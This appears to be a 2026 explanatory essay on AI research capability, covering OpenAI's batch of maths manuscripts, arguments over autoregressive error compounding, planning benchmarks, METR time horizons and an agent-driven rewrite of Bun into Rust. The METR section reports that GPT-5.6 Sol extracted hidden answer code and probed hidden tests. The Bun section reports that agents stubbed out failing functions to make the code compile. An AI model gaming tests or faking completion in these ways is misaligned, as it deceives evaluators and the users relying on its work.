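On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by a model it had not released. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. Another claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis implies that no zero has a real part above 1/2, and the manuscript claims to prove a weaker bound of 7/8. "If a human did this, it would be an instant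 Fields Medal," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release in its first days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model completely solved roughly 6% of those it tried, by OpenAI's count. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than find exceptions to other people's conjectures. OpenAI said that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), it also said that almost all of the results came from one agent and one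 prompt. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

Some of the proofs are more trustworthy than others. About 42% of the main results came with a full Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Human mathematicians make such mistakes too, but OpenAI released several hundred papers on the same day.

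Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) gives the fullest later account of how mathematicians responded. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of those without Lean proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones had. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. It is strange to call a proof "new knowledge" when no person understands it yet, even if it is correct. An independent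 advisory group of mathematicians, quoted in ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, said the release only begins the process of human understanding.

The most useful outside evidence comes from Epoch's list. Bloom chose its 68 problems in August, before the release, because they were difficult and mathematicians cared about them. OpenAI therefore had no say in the selection, and its model still solved many of them. Even if many of the 722 manuscripts turn out to be wrong or dull, it is no longer tenable to claim that a language model never produces anything both original and effective in mathematics.

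It is less clear whether the model can find good questions. The mathematician Daniel Litt says that in his own work, discovering the right intermediate statement is often much harder than proving it. Some mathematicians suspect the model invented some of the problems in the release, because those problems were probably too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked. If they are right, the model has begun to do part of the work that Litt often finds harder than proof, though an obscure question is much easier to invent than one that opens up a field.

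### Who found the enzyme system first?

In mathematics, an idea whose origin is disputed may also come from someone's unpublished work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had learned of his progress with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and adopted their method. Bubeck denied this. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution followed a similar method, although Bubeck said the model had solved a related, simpler problem by completely different means.

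A similar dispute broke out in biology the same month. On 23 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a "novel enzyme system" in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes, has a similar pattern.

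According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepted that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed credit only for finding the pattern beside it and suggesting that the two belong together. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, and said they didn't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own announcement.

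Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. His account appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The group had found the repeating array and the associated protein more than a year earlier but had not published. It had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing its key findings with the model. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later versions. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

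There is no public evidence that Anthropic's denial is false. If it is true, Claude found the pattern independently, though Mestre's group already knew of it. That would weaken Anthropic's claim to have been first, but not the evidence that its agents can notice something worth investigating in a mass of raw data. The Copenhagen work would even strengthen that evidence, since a second group had found the same pattern and thought it worth years of study. If the denial is false, Claude may have retrieved the finding from a private source that no literature search would have revealed. Anthropic could publish its exact prompts to show how far its scientists steered the agents.

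### Training a model on the past

Researchers could avoid such disputes by training a model only on text from before a known discovery and testing whether it can make the discovery itself. A model trained only on text written up to 1904 would not have seen Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. If it proposed that two people moving at different speeds can disagree about whether events are simultaneous, it would have changed the rules of physics, the kind of creativity that mathematics problems hardly test.

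The model in this experiment might fail simply because it was a poor model, since the surviving text from before 1905 is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens that developers now use. Later editions and modern introductions could leak the answer into the training text. The question could also leak it, because asking what follows if light has the same speed for every observer reveals much of what Einstein had to decide for himself. A success would be impressive only if the researchers gave the model the puzzles of the time and no hint about which assumption to drop.

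Epoch's 68 problems offer some of the same protection with modern models. As of late October, no model Epoch had tested had a published knowledge cut-off later than June 2026. None of the problems had been solved by then, so the solutions should not have been in the training data. But the models were given the questions with their terms already defined, and only had to find a proof or a disproof.

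### Patterns without a literature

In a *Nature Communications* study, Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tried to test leading language models, including versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, without involving any human knowledge. The models had to abstract the key features of data, solve inverse problems (working back from a result to whatever produced it), and predict or generate short sequences. Zenil explains the reasoning behind the study in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). He regards science as compression. For example, a law of motion reproduces in a few lines a table of planetary positions that can fill a book.

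Computer scientists measure this with the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols:

K(s) = the length of the shortest program that outputs s

A million digits of "010101…" have a very low K, because a short program can print them by repeating "01". A million coin tosses have a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of tosses can print them. An ideal system would find every real pattern and would find none in pure chance. By this standard, the best way to continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is with 32, because "keep doubling" is a very short rule. The shortest rule is usually a sensible guess, but it can be wrong. Joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 31 regions as the number of points rises from one to six.

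Zenil's team found that some newer models did worse than their predecessors. He suspects that developers have tuned them to do well on tests designed for people, and that this has weakened something deeper. That is possible, but the trend is the opposite in mathematics, where only the newest of five models solved any of Epoch's problems. Either the test misses an ability that matters for discovery, or these systems have found other ways to make up for the weakness it detects. Zenil favours the second explanation. He says that the systems now proving old conjectures combine language models with programs that work with formal rules.

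That would limit models on their own, but not agents, which can use such programs. Zenil himself told Nautilus that large-scale pattern matching had taken models further than he expected. His definition of superintelligence is also unusually strict. It requires flawless abstraction and prediction, so a system could outdo every scientist alive and still not qualify.

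## Can a system that predicts one word at a time plan?

A long proof or program runs to thousands of tokens, and a language model writes it from left to right without being able to delete anything. Some critics think this means its answers must go wrong sooner or later. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the argument in a formula. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

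P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time. Plans would suffer in the same way, because one impossible step can spoil all the later ones. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In earlier Twitter posts, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he said that training can reduce e but can't remove the problem. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

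### What the formula assumes

The algebra is right. Miranda (2026) lists the assumptions behind it in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

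Some tokens are riskier than others. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might write "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", but it will hardly ever get the full stop wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. Suppose 20 tokens in an answer of 1,000 each have a 1% chance of error, and the others each have a 0.001% chance. The whole answer will be correct about 81% of the time. But longer answers usually contain more key tokens, so the chance of a fully correct answer still falls with length, though more slowly.

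Errors also come in clusters. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 100 tokens each and makes 100 mistakes in total. If the mistakes are scattered at random, about 37 answers will have none, but if they all fall in the same ten answers, 90 will have none. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the formula as an upper limit on success because one error makes the next more likely. That reasoning is mistaken because an answer with one error has already failed by this standard, so further errors make no difference.

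Recovery matters much more. A model that notices a wrong step can write a correction and carry on from there. Suppose it leaves the right path with probability 0.01 at each step and, once off it, returns with probability 0.2. Howe and Yampolskiy used the same kind of two-state chain for ambiguity in conversation. In the long run, the share of steps on the right path, x, satisfies

x = 0.99x + 0.2(1 − x)

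The first term covers steps that stay on the path and the second covers steps that return to it. So 0.21x = 0.2, and x is about 95%. After the first few dozen steps, the length of the answer makes no difference to x.

LeCun's slide refers readers to *Faith and Fate* (2023), but that paper contains almost the same calculation. It proves that if each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong path becomes right again with probability at most c, then the chance of a correct result after many steps approaches at most c/(c + ε). With c = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is at most about 9%. The paper presents this as a limitation because it assumes that recoveries are lucky, with a second mistake happening to cancel the first. The accuracy of long answers therefore depends on how often models repair their mistakes, which can't be inferred from the fact that they write one token at a time.

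Recovery is also more useful in some jobs than in others. Mathematicians can use a valid proof even if the model took several wrong turns to reach it, but a customer will mind if an agent has already sent money to the wrong account. Miranda points out that a program such as the Lean proof checker can identify invalid steps so that a model can go back and try again. He proposes testing whether the formula or the two-state chain better fits systems with such a checker, but reports no results.

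### How accuracy limits length

Even without recovery, the formula has a hopeful side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate how long a task a model can finish. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to the success rate s that a user requires gives t ln p = ln s, so the longest task is

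H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. That improvement of 0.9 percentage points would barely change the score on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. If a user needs the model to succeed nine times out of ten, H is only about 10 steps at p = 0.99.

Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a task that needed no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly. But even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

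At a constant accuracy of 99%, it would have lasted about 69 turns, so its accuracy must have been falling. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, so length alone lowered it. It fell further with more errors. Models with over 200 billion weights handled a long correct history almost perfectly, but they too did worse after seeing mistakes that appeared to be their own.

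This makes sense for a system that learned to continue text, because a text full of wrong sums is likely to contain more of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism for single tokens, where an error leaves the model continuing a text unlike the correct ones it should be following. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for the effect. If the error rate starts at q and each earlier error adds to it in proportion to a constant c, then at step t it is roughly

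q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the error rate reaches about 11% by the fiftieth step. The paper didn't fit these constants to any model, so the example shows only how quickly such a problem could grow.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the models no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each answer afresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason first, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

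Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. When models had to answer immediately, even very large ones couldn't manage more than six. Among models that could reason first, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is an unusually simple task, which an agent could do without mistakes by writing a short program. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that predicting one word at a time is bound to fail after a few hundred tokens.

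### Kambhampati's case against planning

Planning requires choosing the steps and their order, unlike adding up a list, which only requires following someone else's plan. Kambhampati has argued for years that language models can't plan by themselves. He thinks they do what he calls "approximate retrieval", producing the sort of plan that people have written for similar problems. Such a plan often contains sensible steps but ignores how they affect each other. For example, someone who wants to paint a ladder and a ceiling might plan to paint the ladder first, then find it still wet when they need to stand on it.

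Kambhampati suggests adding outside verifiers, in an arrangement he calls *LLM-Modulo*. The model proposes a plan, programs check it and describe any faults, and the model tries again. The system accepts only plans that pass the checks, so its answers are as reliable as the checkers. He doubts that a model can do the checking itself, because he thinks it judges plans by the same approximate retrieval it uses to write them.

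A coding agent that runs tests and reads the errors already works in roughly the way Kambhampati recommends, so agents may be able to plan even if he is right about models on their own. But many jobs have no good verifier. No program can tell, for example, whether a plan for opening a restaurant will work.

### From five blocks to hundreds

To test his claim, Kambhampati and his colleagues built PlanBench, a set of planning problems whose solutions a program can check. In its best-known problems, called Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but renames everything, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and unstacking one becomes "feast". The new names make no difference to a conventional planning program, but a model that relies on what people have written about blocks should do much worse.

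The early results fitted his view. In 2023, GPT-4 solved roughly a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the renamed ones. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved about 98% of the ordinary problems but only about half of the renamed ones.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested newer models on four groups of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld and a logistics problem with disguised names. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided. When it only had to translate each problem into a formal language and a conventional planner did the search, it scored 100% on three groups and over 90% on the fourth. Kambhampati could cite GPT-5.4's improvement as support for outside tools, but Gemini 3 Flash hardly gained from the same method.

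PlanBench had also become too easy. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 new and much harder tasks of eight kinds, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In half of the tests, random strings replaced the names of all actions and objects. The table shows how many tasks some of the models solved. It also includes Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won part of an international competition in 2023.

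| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Models could have solved some of the renamed tasks by recognising a familiar puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban. But with random names it solved only seven fewer tasks among those four kinds and seven fewer among the other four, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

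Results varied widely by type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 38, but it solved only 16 of the 45 Rovers tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 34. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and could solve some tasks in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Any valid plan counted, however long, and Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners are still far better at finding the shortest one.

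Several of the plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729. A system that made a fatal mistake on 1% of steps would complete a plan of that length about once in 35 million attempts. Because this was GPT-5's longest success, it is weak evidence of how reliably the model writes long plans, but it does rule out a fixed error rate that high.

In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. The method is old, so Kambhampati could say the model retrieved it. But to apply it to hundreds of blocks, the model still has to keep track of where each one is. LeCun made a related concession in the interview when he said that most people learn their plans from others rather than invent them. If a model can solve the problem by retrieving a general method and applying it correctly, we can't predict where it will fail by calling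 the process retrieval.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names. Anyone relying on its plans would therefore want a program to check them, as Kambhampati recommends.

### Apple's puzzles

The argument about planning intensified in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly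 helped.

These results seemed to show that the models only imitated reasoning. But with N disks the puzzle takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a system with a fixed accuracy per move would solve the puzzle without a mistake, calculated with the compounding-error formula.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy | 99.99% accuracy |
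|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 | 98.7 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 | 36 | 90 |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 4 |

A system that makes individual moves as reliably as before will therefore seem to collapse when a few disks are added. Sinha and colleagues think this is roughly what happened. The models followed the correct method for many moves before going wrong, so they had the right plan but failed to carry it out.

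Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model as his co-author. He pointed out that the largest puzzles needed more moves than the models were allowed to write, and that the models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list short. When he asked for a program that would print the moves, the models could write one. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three without breaking the rules about who may be left together. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

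His point about output limits explains only the largest towers. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, and Claude was already failing there despite being well within its limit. Compounding errors explain those failures better, but they don't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that took 31 moves, yet it failed a river crossing with three pairs that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the training data contained few river crossings of that size. Kambhampati's view predicts this kind of failure, though a year later newer models were doing well on tasks with random names.

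### Thinking for longer

Another of LeCun's objections is that a model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question, whereas people spend longer on difficult problems. But he also said that the total computation grows with the number of tokens, so a model can do more computation on a hard question by writing more before it answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning when Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in its tasks, and on some tasks it used up its limit of about 65,000 tokens.

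In the same interview, LeCun predicted that systems able to plan their answers would soon appear, with a design "extremely different" from that of models that predict one token at a time. He expected them to search for a good answer in an abstract space, using something like his world models, and then turn it into words. Systems that plan their answers did appear, but the ones in these tests still produce both their reasoning and their answers one token at a time.

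### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model might also look ahead without writing anything down. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". They found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme.

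The researchers then changed these features, much as Gurnee and colleagues later swapped "spider" for "ant". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted an unrelated word such as "green", the model usually wrote a line that led up to it. In a test on 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the couplet they tested, making the same change at other points had no effect. The plan also affected the words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like", which set up a comparison with a rabbit.

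This is good evidence that a model trained to predict the next token can choose a later word first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. *What's the Plan?* (2026) used simpler methods on many other models and found planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. The paper reports that changing the models' internal vectors could alter a rhyme or the answer to a question.

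*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard. It counts something as planning only if the same internal representation helps cause both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as when a representation of "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

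A plan can last from one token to the next for as long as the model can still read the text that gave rise to it. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post, describes a model as a function that has no hidden state of mind and clears any concepts or strategies after each token. Even so, a transformer processes the earlier text in the same way each time, so whatever it worked out at the line break is available again when it chooses the next word.

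### From a couplet to a project

Choosing a rhyme is still far simpler than planning a project. Haiku had to choose one word and reach it within a single line, and nothing could happen along the way to disrupt the plan. LeCun's usual example of serious planning is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The traveller first has to get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street. The traveller can't settle all these details in advance without knowing how long a taxi will take to arrive. A good planner starts with a rough outline, fills in each part when it comes up and changes the rest when something goes wrong.

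LeCun said in the interview that nobody knew how to train a system to find the right levels of detail for itself. He accepted that a language model could produce such an outline for a familiar trip, but expected it to fail in situations unlike any in its training. The results with random names count against the strongest version of that prediction. However, every task in those tests came with a complete list of the possible actions and their exact effects, so the model could work out the entire plan before acting and never had to deal with anything unexpected.

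An agent can write its project plan in a file and revise it as the work goes on, so it doesn't have to keep the plan in its internal vectors. But it still has to find out what the plan should contain, and the coding agents that Liu and colleagues put in plan mode often didn't do this.

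## How far do models already act on their own?

An agent that starts with an incomplete plan may still finish the job if it discovers what is missing as it works. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a job can be before agents usually fail at it. Its results concern autonomy in the sense of working unaided. In principle, an agent could do a year's work this way without choosing any goals or learning anything it would remember afterwards.

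### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, since 2 × 8 = 4 × 4. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed.

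An agent then attempts over a hundred tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve to the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this is a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. It can take the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the formula gives 1/2, so the agent should succeed on half of the tasks of that length.

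Suppose H is 16 hours and β is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour one. Its chance reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about ten minutes. Someone who wants to leave an agent completely unsupervised may care more about the ten minutes than the 16 hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

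A model's "time horizon" measures how long tasks take people, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, according to METR, its model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, the figure referred to a person's working time. A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on average at two-hour tasks, but its success rate can vary widely between them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks belonged to which group could rely on the agent much more than a user who knew only the average.

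### From minutes to hours

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The first four values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
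| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It doubled at least eight times in the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, or about once every four and a half months. The individual values are much less certain than the trend. METR had estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on its older set of tasks, so changing the tasks added more than an hour to its estimate for the same model.

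METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent often fails. Its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and once an agent can do most of the longest ones, that 50% point lies beyond the data. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and had added no newer model by August.

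The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can score, and the people METR times have no more background information than the agent. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, not by someone with years on the project. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

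Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer. The horizons there also grew exponentially, but they started at very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. So an agent might complete a day's programming but fail at another job that takes a person ten minutes.

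### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The model's estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

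| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years, mainly because discarding the attempts left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It thinks the model isn't significantly ahead of its rivals, but bases this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend.

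Counting cheating as failure seems right if the aim is to predict how useful an agent will be, because a customer who asks for a working program doesn't want one that passes the tests by reading the answers. But in some of these attempts, the model may have used skills that would also have let it solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate what it can do. METR adds that the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats.

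OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions in response. It still advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

METR's tasks take people at most a few days, but agents have completed at least one project that would probably have taken people far longer. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must state when to release each piece of memory. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory when its developers got this wrong. Another language, Rust, releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that had caused the crashes.

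In May 2026 Sumner had Claude agents translate all of Bun from Zig to Rust (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. The work took eleven days, with about 64 agents running at once at its peak. At Anthropic's usual prices it would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

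Sumner decided to convert the whole program at once and to keep its structure, so that his team would recognise the new version. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. More agents then went through the program to determine how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read the results and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

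For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent made the corrections. None of the code worked at first. Once Sumner had the agents sort out how the parts of the program depended on each other, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves.

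Bun's existing tests probably mattered as much as the reviewers did. Developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and the Rust versions. On one operating system, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The agents could run the program, see what failed and try again. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Agents in the TiGanEval experiments failed most often when their instructions left out requirements, but in Bun's case the tests and the old program supplied nearly all the requirements.

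Sumner monitored the agents for most of the eleven days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Soon after the translation began, agents sharing the same files started undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which did satisfy the request. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped within hours.

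Sumner's team later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests had missed. Most were in code that looked the same in both languages but meant different things. In Zig, an `assert` statement checks that something is true, and any function called inside it always runs. The agents replaced it with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of the released version, along with any function call inside it. One of these functions updated a list that Bun needed when a programmer edited a web page, so the code worked during development but failed for users. The agents had treated the Rust statement as if it meant the same as the Zig one, although neither language is ambiguous.

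Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's reputation. Nobody independently tested his estimate of a year. But the result is a real product. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new version of Bun in the copy of Claude Code on his computer. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs. In one test, after 2,000 repetitions of the same job, the new version used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old one.

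Three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,000 hours, or 375 times the 16 hours where METR's reliable measurements stop. Much of the translation could be split up file by file, though, so this total doesn't show that the agents had a 6,000-hour horizon. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Untangling how the parts fitted together and fixing the last failures were harder to divide, so the project was somewhere between a long list of short jobs and one very long one.

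### When no program can check the result

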